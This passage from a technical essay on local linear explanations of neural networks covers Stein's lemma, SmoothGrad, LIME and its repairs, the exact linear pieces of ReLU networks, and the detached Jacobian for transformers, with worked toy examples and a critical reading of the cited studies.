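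The essay also offers a warning. Neurons often seem to have different filters for natural and artificial stimuli, and researchers have tended to explain the difference as adaptation by the neuron. But a fixed nonlinear function would produce the same pattern, because its best linear fit depends on where one samples it. (Noise experiments can also estimate the higher-order terms of a Wiener series, of which this fit is the first-order term.)

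### Why a fitted slope is an average gradient

Under Gaussian sampling, fitting a line gives the same result as taking derivatives. This follows from Stein's lemma, and the proof is short.

Let $a$ be a random input drawn from a Gaussian centred on $x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate and density $p(a)$. The derivative of the density is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i} = -\frac{a_i - x_i}{\sigma^2}\,p(a)$$

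Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$. The boundary terms vanish as long as $f$ doesn't grow absurdly fast, because the Gaussian falls off so steeply:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\,p\,da = -\int f\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\,da = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - x_i)f(a)\big]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

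The left side is the average gradient over the neighbourhood. The right side is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the least-squares slope when the inputs are independent. So the coefficients of the fitted line are the average gradient, even if the network is far from linear in the neighbourhood.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, used this identity to show that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation. SmoothGrad averages gradients, while C-LIME, a continuous version of LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the raw features and fits an ordinary regression. Their theorem covers any Gaussian noise, including noise that is correlated across features. They state it for any function, but it needs some continuity. A decision tree's output is a step function with a gradient of zero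 almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would return zero while the regression would still give a nonzero slope. ReLU networks have kinks but no jumps, so the identity holds for them.

C-LIME leaves out the masking, the distance weights and the limit on the number of features, so the theorem doesn't directly cover LIME as people use it on words and patches. A close analogue holds for on/off features. If each feature is switched off independently of the others, a feature's least-squares coefficient equals the average change in output from switching it on, taken over all settings of the other features. This fit also averages over the neighbourhood, but it averages finite changes in output instead of slopes.

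### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, came to averaging from the other direction. They suspected that small-scale roughness was behind the scattered dots in saliency maps. To check, they moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially along the way. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies:

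$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Averaging works well on the function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. It multiplies the oscillating part of the derivative by $e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.005$, the averaged slope is 1.0000 everywhere, which correctly describes the function at any scale a person would care about.

For an image network, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye on 200 randomly chosen images because they had no ground truth to compare the maps with. They acknowledge that the dots in the original maps might have accurately shown what the network does. The regression view gives a better reason to use SmoothGrad than the appearance of its maps, because the method estimates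 the slopes of the best linear fit over a stated neighbourhood.

Of the two routes to this fit, averaging gradients gets one number per input feature from each sample, while regression gets a single number, the network's output. Agarwal and colleagues derive sample sizes sufficient for a given accuracy. As the number of features increases, these grow only logarithmically for SmoothGrad but slightly faster than linearly for C-LIME. SmoothGrad also converged faster in their experiments. Regression is still the only option for someone who can query a model but can't differentiate it.

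They also prove that neither explanation can change by more than $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $G$ is the largest gradient of the network. A wider neighbourhood therefore guarantees a more stable explanation, but it does so by averaging the network's behaviour over a larger region. This stability is not evidence that the explanation describes the input in question.

### The toy network at (1, 1)

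The gradient of $g$ is (1, 1) where the inputs sum to between 0 and 1, and (0, 0) elsewhere. By Stein's lemma, the fitted slope for each input is therefore the probability that a random sample lands in that strip. Samples around (1, 1) have a sum with mean 2 and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, so with $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution the slope is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

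The table gives this slope for three widths, along with two measures of how well the line fits: the root-mean-square error and $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the line accounts for.

| Width $\sigma$ | Slope for each input | Root-mean-square error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.161 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

At the smallest width, nearly every sample lies on the flat part of $g$, and the fit agrees with the tangent. At a width of 1, about a sixth of the samples land in the strip. At a width of 2, many overshoot it, so the slope falls again. The slope does not settle at a "true" value other than zero at any width.

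The two measures of fit also rank the widths in opposite orders. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the line is almost never wrong by a noticeable amount, but it explains almost none of what little variation there is. A fidelity score is therefore not very informative without its neighbourhood, and comparing scores from different neighbourhoods is even less so.

Masking gives yet another answer. The four on/off corners have outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, and an unweighted regression on them gives

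$$0.25 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

The coefficient of 0.5 is an average, because switching an input on raises the output by 1 if the other input is off and by 0 if it is on. The line is off by 0.25 at every corner, including (1, 1) itself, where it predicts 1.25. With LIME's distance weights, each coefficient becomes $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$, which is 0.27 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.02 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

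Integrated gradients, with the baseline (0, 0), also gave 0.5 to each input. The two methods agree partly because both depend on how the output changes as inputs move towards "off". *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth image models, LIME's coefficient for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

Each of these answers is the correct least-squares fit to $g$ over some set of inputs. For example, "each input has a coefficient of 0.161" is true for Gaussian samples of width 1 around (1, 1). The claim has to include the neighbourhood, because no one could check it otherwise.

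### How fitted surrogates fail

The first problem is random variation. For $g$ with $\sigma = 1$, SmoothGrad with 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.05, a third of the slope it is estimating. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it returns exactly zero in about 89% of runs because no sample falls in the strip.

LIME's distance weights make the problem worse by leaving few useful samples. Suppose an image has 20 patches, each switched off with a probability of one half, and $\sigma = 1$. A typical copy has ten patches missing, so its weight is $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. A few copies with small changes dominate the fit, and 1,000 samples are worth about as much as 21 equally weighted ones, for a regression with 21 unknowns. *GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME converges in this setting with a sample size that grows exponentially with both the number of features and $1/\sigma^2$. This is an upper limit, so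 LIME may need far fewer samples, but the weights do cause an exponential loss of useful samples. *GLIME* instead builds the weights into the sampling, so that every copy counts equally.

Even with infinitely many samples, LIME can give coefficients of different sizes to features that matter equally. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME for tables of numbers, where the usual implementation cuts each feature's range into quartiles. The surrogate's inputs then record only whether each feature of a sample falls in the same quartile as in the explained input. When the function being explained is linear, each coefficient is proportional to the function's slope for that feature, and features that the function ignores get zero. However, the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature. For $10x_1 - 10x_2$ at one input, the coefficients were 11.4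 and −4.1 with a width of 1.

With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared. By their theorem, the coefficient is the feature's slope times the difference between the feature's weighted means inside and outside the quartile. At certain widths the two means are equal, so the feature drops out of the explanation however steep its slope is. Curvature can't be the cause, because the function is exactly linear. In a companion paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), they find that the method also produces misleading artefacts for models that are constant on boxes, such as decision trees.

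LIME's neighbourhood may not even be centred on the input. The version that Garreau and von Luxburg study draws samples from the overall distribution of the data and then down-weights distant ones. If the data have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the weighted samples for an input $\xi$ and a width $\nu$ have their centre at

$$\frac{\nu^2\mu + s^2\xi}{\nu^2 + s^2}$$

LIME's default kernel width for $n$ features is $\tfrac34\sqrt n$. For 13 features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the width is 2.7, and the centre of the weighted samples lies 88% of the way from the input to the average of the data. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) say, with some justification, that the default "cannot be regarded as truly local".

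In their measurements on a wine dataset with 13 features, the root-mean-square error of LIME's predicted probabilities for one classifier rose from 0.009 at a width of 0.1 to 0.652 at the default width. Always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, and a regression with a constant term can't do worse than a constant on the samples it was fitted to. So the surrogate probably did badly because it was fitted in one neighbourhood and tested in another.

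Many samples are also unlike anything the network encounters in use. Photographs don't contain flat grey patches, and adding noise to each feature independently ignores the dependence between features, so altered medical records may describe patients with impossible combinations of values. SmoothGrad's noise can push pixels outside their valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise in the maps to this effect in a simple experiment. A regression gives unrealistic samples the same weight as realistic ones at the same distance, so the coefficients may partly describe behaviour that never occurs in practice.

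### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Shrestha and colleagues change both the samples and the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws samples from a ball around the input, then fits a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x_i - t)$, each of which is zero up to a threshold $t$ and rises linearly above it. In tests with five datasets, three types of model and six widths, its error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from the change in sampling. Shrestha and colleagues write that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every case, but their results include one in which LEMON's was slightly lower (0.007 against 0.008).

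Adding hinges also makes the surrogate harder to read, because it is no longer a single linear map and the reader has to keep track of thresholds as well as coefficients. With enough hinges, the surrogate could match the network very closely but be as hard to read as the network itself.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the linear model but moves the samples to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It starts from 150 points close to the input. For each, an adversarial attack (a search for the smallest change that alters the prediction) finds a point just across the boundary, and a second attack moves that point just back across it. A logistic regression then separates the two sets. Across 18 combinations of dataset and network, the best variant of *ABLE* reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. Khadka and colleagues also measured stability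 as the overlap between the top five features before and after a small change to the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The most stable variant scored 0.932, against 0.903 for *GLIME* and 0.878 for LIME.

The difference in $R^2$ is hard to interpret because each method was scored on samples from its own neighbourhood. Changing the width alone raised the $R^2$ for $g$ from 0.01 to 0.63. The stability scores don't have this problem, but the advantage over *GLIME* in stability is small.

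*ABLE* also differs from LIME in that it describes the nearest place where the decision would change, which may be far from the input. Suppose $g$ counts as "true" above 0.5. The nearest boundary to (1, 1) is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$, more than one unit away, and a surrogate fitted there would correctly give both inputs equal weight. Such an explanation is useful to someone who wants a different decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. But an attack that follows the gradient would never find this boundary, because the gradient around (1, 1) is zero. Khadka and colleagues include a variant that needs only the model's outputs, which would have a better chance of finding it.

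Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object to averaging over a neighbourhood. They consider a model that uses $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $a_3x_3 + a_4x_4$ when it is positive. For an input with negative $x_6$, the third and fourth features play no part in the prediction, yet LIME can give them credit. If $x_6 = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, 31% of the samples have a positive $x_6$. By Stein's lemma, a linear fit to Gaussian samples then gives the third feature a coefficient of $0.31a_3$, which is accurate for the neighbourhood as a whole but wrong for the rule that applies to the input.

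Their alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs by which features matter for them. It trains one model with all the features, then one model for each feature with that feature left out, and records how much worse each prediction becomes without it. It then clusters the data points by these losses and gives every point the average losses of its cluster. A new input takes the explanation of the nearest cluster.

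The averages are steadier than single explanations, and they avoid mixing the two rules in the example as long as the clusters separate them. However, the losses measure how well retrained models predict the true outcomes. If two features carry the same information, a model trained without one can rely on the other, and the omitted feature will look unimportant even if the original network depends on it heavily. R-LOCO is therefore better suited to finding which features are informative in a region of the data than to explaining what a particular trained network does there.

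## The exact linear piece of a ReLU network

A linear approximation fitted to a neighbourhood depends on which neighbourhood is chosen. In a ReLU network, the linear piece is a natural choice because the network's weights and biases determine both the linear function and the boundaries of the region where it is exact.

### Why the network is linear on each piece

In a ReLU network, the diagonal matrix of slopes $D_\ell$ has a 1 for each unit of layer $\ell$ that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying by $D_\ell$ has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so the layer's output is

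$$h_\ell = D_\ell\,(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell), \qquad h_0 = x$$

All the nonlinearity is now in the matrices $D_\ell$, which depend on $x$. Consider only inputs with the same activation pattern, meaning that the same units are on for all of them. For these inputs every $D_\ell$ is a fixed matrix. Each layer then multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, and a chain of such steps amounts to a single step of the same kind. For any one output, there are therefore weights $w$ and a constant $c$ such that

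$$f(x) = w\cdot x + c$$

for every input with that pattern.

The region has a simple shape. A first-layer unit switches where a weighted sum of the inputs crosses zero, which happens along a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, the sums in the second layer are also linear in $x$, and the same reasoning carries on through the network. An activation pattern is therefore equivalent to a list of linear inequalities, one per hidden unit. The inputs that satisfy them all form a convex region with flat sides, which is the linear piece. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove this for any network whose nonlinear functions consist of straight segments. (Transformers have no such pieces, because attention multiplies activations by one another.)

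The toy network $g$ has two hidden units and three pieces:

| Region | First unit | Second unit | $g$ on this piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 < 0$ | off | off | $0\cdot x + 0$ |
| $0 < x_1 + x_2 < 1$ | on | off | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | on | on | $0\cdot x + 1$ |

Two units could have four patterns, but the second unit of $g$ is never on while the first is off, because the second turns on only at a larger sum.

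### Computing a piece

The algorithm follows directly from the proof:

1. Run the network on the input and record which hidden units are on.
2. Delete the inactive units with all their connections, and let the active ones pass their values on unchanged.
3. Multiply the remaining weight matrices together to get $w$.
4. Subtract $w\cdot x$ from the output to get $c$.

At (1, 1) both units of $g$ are on, so nothing needs deleting. The weights cancel to (0, 0), as before, and the constant is $1 - 0 = 1$.

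The third step gives exactly the gradient, so in practice a single backward pass replaces the deleting and multiplying. The linear piece also includes the constant and the borders of the region where it holds.

Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, uses these ideas to turn a whole classifier into a list of linear ones. It goes through the training data and adds a piece to the list whenever it finds a new activation pattern. For each piece, it removes the redundant inequalities, leaving those that form the piece's borders. The coefficients in these inequalities help to explain why an input belongs to this piece and not to a neighbouring one, which can't be read from the weights $w$ because they describe the calculation only once the pattern is fixed.

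*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar toolkit, Aletheia, which handles regression as well as classification. For each piece, it reports how many training examples fall inside and how well the piece's linear model predicts those examples and the rest of the training set. The count is useful because a linear model deserves less trust if its piece contains two training examples than if it contains two thousand, and the formula alone doesn't show how many there are.

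### What exactness buys

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on small greyscale pictures of clothing, using networks with ten hidden units. On 600 test images per task, OpenBox's linear pieces reproduced the network's predictions exactly, as the algebra guarantees. LIME's surrogates were somewhat inaccurate at telling ankle boots from bags and very inaccurate at telling coats from pullovers. Some of the probabilities they predicted were below 0 or above 1.

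A second test is more informative because its result doesn't follow from the algebra. Chu and colleagues set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. Zeroing the pixels that OpenBox picked always changed the prediction more, on average, than zeroing those that LIME picked. Setting a pixel to zero can change the image enough to move it into another piece, so the weights were useful somewhat beyond the region where they are exact.

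They also argue that their explanations are consistent, because all inputs in a piece share the same weights. For about half the images, the nearest neighbour had the same explanation. But the training images for these networks occupied only 78 pieces in one task and 23 in the other. In a larger network, neighbouring images may rarely share a piece.

Exactness also doesn't solve the problem of saturation. The linear piece of $g$ at (1, 1) is $0\cdot x + 1$, which is exact wherever the two inputs sum to more than 1 but gives both of them a weight of zero.

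### The constant term

In that piece the output equals the constant $c$. This is a problem for attribution because gradient times input distributes only $w\cdot x$ among the inputs and leaves $c$ unassigned.

The constant $c$ is the value that the linear piece would have at zero if it extended that far. In $g$ it doesn't, so $c$ isn't a baseline, the output that the network would give with no input. The output at (0, 0) is 0, while $c$ is 1. Like a contribution, $c$ also depends on the reference value. Measuring the inputs from a point $m$ instead of from zero changes it to $c + w\cdot m$.

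The constant comes entirely from the biases. Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient method therefore gives each bias a share equal to the bias times the derivative of the output with respect to it. In $g$ at (1, 1), the second unit has a bias of −1, and the derivative of the output with respect to that bias is also −1, so its share is $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. This accounts for the full output, but it attributes the output to a bias inside the network rather than to either input.

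Removing all the biases before training avoids the problem, because every piece then has $c = 0$. It also restricts what the network can compute. No bias-free ReLU network equals $g$, because doubling the input would have to double the output, and $g$ is 1 at both (1, 1) and (2, 2). A bias-free network can still compute OR at the four corners, for example with

$$x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) = \max(x_1, x_2) \quad\text{for all inputs.}$$

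At (1, 0.9), this network gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. At (0.9, 1), the scores are swapped. At (1, 1), the gradient doesn't exist because the point lies on the border between two pieces. The scores add up correctly, but they hardly seem to explain an OR better than the zeros did.

### How many pieces there are

A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns, and usually far fewer are possible. But depth can produce many linear pieces from few units. For example, the function $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from $\tfrac12$ to 1. Applying the function again adds a layer of two units and doubles the number of pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Ten layers, with 20 units in all, give 1,024 pieces.

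Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folding of this kind, with specially built weights, to prove that the largest possible number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found far fewer pieces in networks with random initial weights. The average number of pieces along a straight line through the input space grew only in proportion to the number of units, regardless of depth. Training did not change this much in their experiments. The total number of pieces can still be extremely large when the input has hundreds of dimensions.

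For explanations, the number of pieces that contain data is more relevant. Chu and colleagues found 266 such pieces in a network with 22 hidden units, which has about 4.2 million conceivable activation patterns. Sudjianto and colleagues found between 64 and 7,423 in four somewhat larger networks. The highest count came from a credit-scoring network with 160 hidden units and about 7,900 training examples, or nearly one piece per example. In that network, 98.2% of the pieces with data contained either a single example or only examples with the same outcome.

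Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, found an even more extreme case in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, whose 10,000 test images fell into 10,000 different pieces. An explanation shared by all inputs in one of these pieces covers only one test image, so it generalises little.

### How small they are

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest border of its piece. Let $z_j$ be the weighted sum that enters hidden unit $j$, including its bias. Inside the piece, $z_j$ is linear in the input, so the unit would switch at a distance of $|z_j|$ divided by the length of its gradient. The first unit to switch sets the limit:

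$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla z_j(x)\rVert}$$

At (1, 1), the two units of $g$ have sums of 2 and 1, and both gradients have length $\sqrt2$. The distances are 1.41 and 0.71, so $r = 0.71$. At (0.3, 0.4), $r$ is only 0.21.

In the digit network, the median of $r$ was 0.0006, and the largest value for any test image was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the standard scale of 256 grey levels is 0.0039, so the median $r$ is too small to guarantee that an image stays in the same piece when one pixel changes by one grey level. A piece may extend much further in other directions, since $r$ measures only the distance to the nearest boundary.

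Leaving a piece needn't make much difference to the explanation. When unit $j$ switches, the weights change by

$$\pm\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,\nabla z_j$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's output and its derivative comes from the layers above. If the rest of the network barely responds to the unit, crossing the border barely changes $w$. In $g$ the effect is drastic, because crossing the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ takes the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 0). The number and size of the pieces are therefore poor measures of nonlinearity unless one also checks how much the weights differ between them.

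### Larger pieces through training

The formula for $r$ suggests how to enlarge pieces: keep each $|z_j|$ large and each gradient small. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective for each hidden unit,

$$\lVert\nabla z_j\rVert^2 + C\max(0,\, 1 - |z_j|)$$

where $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. For the digit network, this raised the median $r$ from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with the accuracy still at 98%. Giving up one percentage point of accuracy raised it to 0.0297, and the 10,000 images then occupied 8,523 pieces. Some of these pieces contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as 1 and 7.

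The method did less for a realistic image classifier, an 18-layer network with about 270,000 inputs. Finding $r$ took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues searched a small box around each image for the largest change in the gradient. The method reduced the median change by only 6%, although it reduced the worst case by 29%. The penalty also produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

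Ordinary training may enlarge some pieces. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk report that late in very long training runs, the borders between pieces move away from the training examples and gather near the decision boundary. This suggests that the size of a piece can depend on training time as well as architecture.

### Image denoisers as filters

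Bias-free networks have been particularly successful at removing noise from images, and here the linear map is easy to read. A denoiser takes a noisy image $y$ and returns an estimate of the clean one. With many outputs, the weights form a matrix:

$$f(y) = A_y\,y + c_y$$

Each row of $A_y$ lists how much every noisy pixel contributes to one output pixel. The row is a filter in the traditional sense, except that it varies with the position and the image.

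Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks*, came to this because denoisers trained on a narrow range of noise levels did badly on stronger noise. The constant $c_y$ was small within the training range but grew sharply outside it, where performance collapsed. They removed every additive constant from the network and retrained it. After training on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, the new network still worked well at 90.

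Scaling helps explain the improvement. A bias-free network's output grows in proportion to its input, so a network that can clean a faint image with weak noise can also clean a bright image with proportionally stronger noise, even if it wasn't trained on noise that strong.

With $c_y = 0$, the rows of $A_y$ account for the whole output. Mohan and colleagues found that in smooth parts of an image, these rows act as filters that average over a wide area, which cancels much of the noise. Near an edge, the filters stretch along it and avoid mixing the two sides. They also widen as the noise gets stronger. Engineers have long designed filters by hand that adapt in similar ways, so the network's filters can be compared with well-understood methods.

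The matrix as a whole is approximately symmetric, and most of its singular values, the factors by which it scales different patterns in the image, are close to zero. It therefore keeps a fairly small set of patterns and suppresses the rest, which are mostly noise.

Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) examined these patterns further in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They found waves that follow the contours and fill the smooth regions of each image. Two networks trained on separate sets of face photographs learned nearly the same denoiser when the sets were large enough. Similar patterns appeared in networks trained on artificial images for which other patterns would work better, which suggests that the waves reflect a tendency of the networks and not just the statistics of photographs.

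However, the matrix $A_y$ describes the filter that the network applied to this noisy image, not how the image determined that filter. Most of the difficult work is probably in selecting the filter. The same $A_y$ would give a poor result on a different photograph.

### From many pieces to the whole function

Each piece describes a tiny part of the input space, and together the pieces describe the network exactly. But a list of 7,423 linear models is no easier to read than the weights it came from, so it needs summarising.

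Sudjianto and colleagues score each feature by averaging its squared coefficient over the pieces, weighting each piece by the number of training examples in it. They also plot the coefficients of many pieces side by side. If a feature's coefficient is positive in every piece, the network's output consistently increases with that feature. If the sign varies, the feature's effect either is nonlinear or depends on other features, and the plot alone can't show which.

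Another is to merge pieces that lie close together and have similar coefficients, then fit a new linear model to the data in each group. On the credit-scoring data, repeated runs ended with 1.55 groups on average, and the merged models predicted slightly better than the network (an AUC of 0.805 against 0.800, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A plain logistic regression would apparently have been enough for this task. On data with a circular boundary between the classes, merging lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. The merged models are fitted to the real outcomes rather than the network's outputs, so they replace the network more than they explain it.

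A single linear piece can sometimes cover almost all of the training data. When Chu and colleagues trained a network on images of coats and pullovers, with constraints that kept its weights sparse and non-negative, one piece held 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. Its linear classifier was right on 89.4% of them. Even if this classifier were wrong on all of the other 126 images, it would be right on 88% of the full set, whereas their ordinary logistic regression was right on 84.7%. They compare the network's behaviour to a "divide and conquer" strategy that sets the difficult images aside, but setting aside so few images can't account for the gap. It seems more likely that the logistic regression was far from the best linear classifier for these data.

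### Linear maps of the auditory cortex

Neuroscience provides a fuller example of reading a collection of maps. In *Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses*, Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues (2020) recorded from electrodes in the brains of five epilepsy patients listening to 30 minutes of stories. They analysed 97 electrodes that responded to speech. Fifty were in Heschl's gyrus, which includes the primary auditory cortex, and 47 in the superior temporal gyrus, a mostly nonprimary area that processes sound later.

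For each electrode, they trained a ReLU network to predict the response from the preceding 400 milliseconds of sound. The input was a grid of 32 frequency bands by 40 time steps, or 1,280 numbers. The standard alternative is a linear receptive field, which applies the same 1,280 weights to every sound. The network predicted the response better than the linear model at 87 of the 97 electrodes. Corrected for noise, the share of the response it explained was higher by an average of 0.07 in Heschl's gyrus and 0.13 in the superior temporal gyrus.

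Keshishian and colleagues extracted the network's linear map at each moment of 40 seconds of test speech to find out what the network computes, since better prediction doesn't show this. Each map has the same format as a linear receptive field, so the two can be compared directly. Only the output layer has a bias, so the constant added to each map's output is the same for every sound, and the maps account for all the variation in the network's output.

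Keshishian and colleagues trained 20 networks per site, each on all but a different twentieth of the data, and analysed the average of their maps rather than the exact map of one network. The averaged map still gives the networks' mean prediction exactly. The researchers then set a weight to zero unless at least 19 networks agreed on its sign, so the final map is no longer exact. They treat this agreement as significance at the 5% level, but any two of the networks shared almost all their training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a result at that level should be.

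The "complexity" of a site measures how much its maps vary. It is computed by putting the maps into a matrix, with a column for each moment, and dividing the sum of the matrix's singular values by the largest. It is 1 if every map is a multiple of the same template, and it rises as the maps become more diverse. Complexity averaged 41.0 in Heschl's gyrus and 59.7 in the superior temporal gyrus. Noise in the maps could also raise the score, and predictions were less accurate in the superior temporal gyrus. But complexity was higher at sites where the network outperformed the linear model by more (a correlation of 0.66), which noise alone would not easily explain.

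By inspecting the maps, Keshishian and colleagues then identified three kinds of change and devised a measure for each:

| Kind of change | What differs between maps | Measure | Heschl's gyrus | Superior temporal gyrus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain change | Overall strength | Standard deviation of the map's magnitude | 0.0046 | 0.0049 |
| Temporal hold | Delay at which a feature has its weight | Longest reliable shift, in steps of 10 ms | 10.1 | 15.7 |
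| Shape change | Pattern over frequency and time | Complexity after aligning the maps in time | 38.8 | 46.8 |

The difference in gain change was not statistically significant, but the other two were.

Temporal hold is the least familiar of these. Suppose a map gives weight to a burst of sound that occurred 50 milliseconds ago. Ten milliseconds later, the weight has moved to a delay of 60 milliseconds, so it still falls on the same burst. This lets the model keep responding to a brief sound for a long time while preserving its fine timing. A fixed linear filter could prolong its response only by spreading its weights over a longer period, which would blur the timing.

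The three measures together predicted a site's complexity with a correlation of 0.94, partly because shape change is itself a version of the complexity score. They also predicted how much the network improved on the linear model (0.76), which is better evidence because the improvement is measured separately. When Keshishian and colleagues clustered the aligned maps at each site, 84.9% of sites had only one main cluster, so at most sites the shape seems to vary around a single template instead of switching between distinct ones.

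The average of all the maps at a site was close to the site's ordinary linear receptive field, though less so at more complex sites. By Stein's lemma, the two should match for Gaussian inputs, but speech isn't Gaussian, so the match need not be exact. The fixed receptive field is therefore roughly an average of the maps, and it loses the variation among them, including the three kinds of change.

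These results describe the fitted networks, and they apply to the brain only as far as the networks capture its responses. The maps were similar across ten random initialisations, so they are probably not accidents of training. But each electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so a change of shape at one site could occur because individual neurons change what they respond to, or because different neurons with fixed preferences become active for different sounds.

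A later study of single neurons makes the second possibility plausible. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) recorded 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus of eight patients. They described the neurons' tuning with linear models of 44 speech features, such as pitch and types of consonant. Each site had a dominant kind of feature, but also contained neurons tuned to other kinds. If such neurons respond only above some threshold, the linear map for their combined signal would differ from sound to sound, even if no neuron changed its tuning.

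## Linear maps in language models: frozen gates and averaged derivatives

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't have the linear pieces of ReLU networks, so researchers have to construct linear maps of them. One approach holds the model's internal multiplying factors fixed at their values for a single prompt, which gives a map that reproduces the output exactly for that prompt. Another averages ordinary derivatives over many prompts, which gives a single approximate map for all of them.

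### The parts of a transformer

At each position, a transformer's residual stream starts as the token's embedding. Each layer adds one update from attention and another from a block of units that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

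Most of the nonlinearity comes from three operations:

- **Normalisation** divides a vector by its root mean square before each update. For example, (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13).
- **Attention** computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each pair of positions, based on how well a "query" vector at position $i$ matches a "key" vector at position $j$. The update at position $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}W_Vx_j$, where $W_V$ is a fixed matrix.
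- **Gated units** multiply a signal by a soft switch. A common one is Swish, $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Many models use SwiGLU, which multiplies one weighted sum by the Swish of another.

### The detached Jacobian

Each of these operations multiplies a signal by a factor that itself depends on the signal, so it has the form $A(x)\cdot x$. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes every $A(x)$ for one prompt and then treats it as a constant:

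| Operation | Held constant | Still variable |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The root mean square | The vector being divided |
| Attention | The weights $a_{ij}$ | The vectors $x_j$ being mixed |
| Swish | $\text{sigmoid}(x)$ | $x$ |
| SwiGLU | The Swish factor | The other weighted sum |

With these factors fixed, every step is linear, and so is the whole chain. The final vector $y$ is then a sum with one matrix per input token:

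$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. Golden calls the matrices $J_i^{+}$ the detached Jacobian, after the software command "detach", which makes a program treat a number as a constant when it computes derivatives. The command doesn't change the model's output. The method needs a model without biases, because a bias would add a constant that the sum leaves out. The image denoisers that inspired the method also have no biases.

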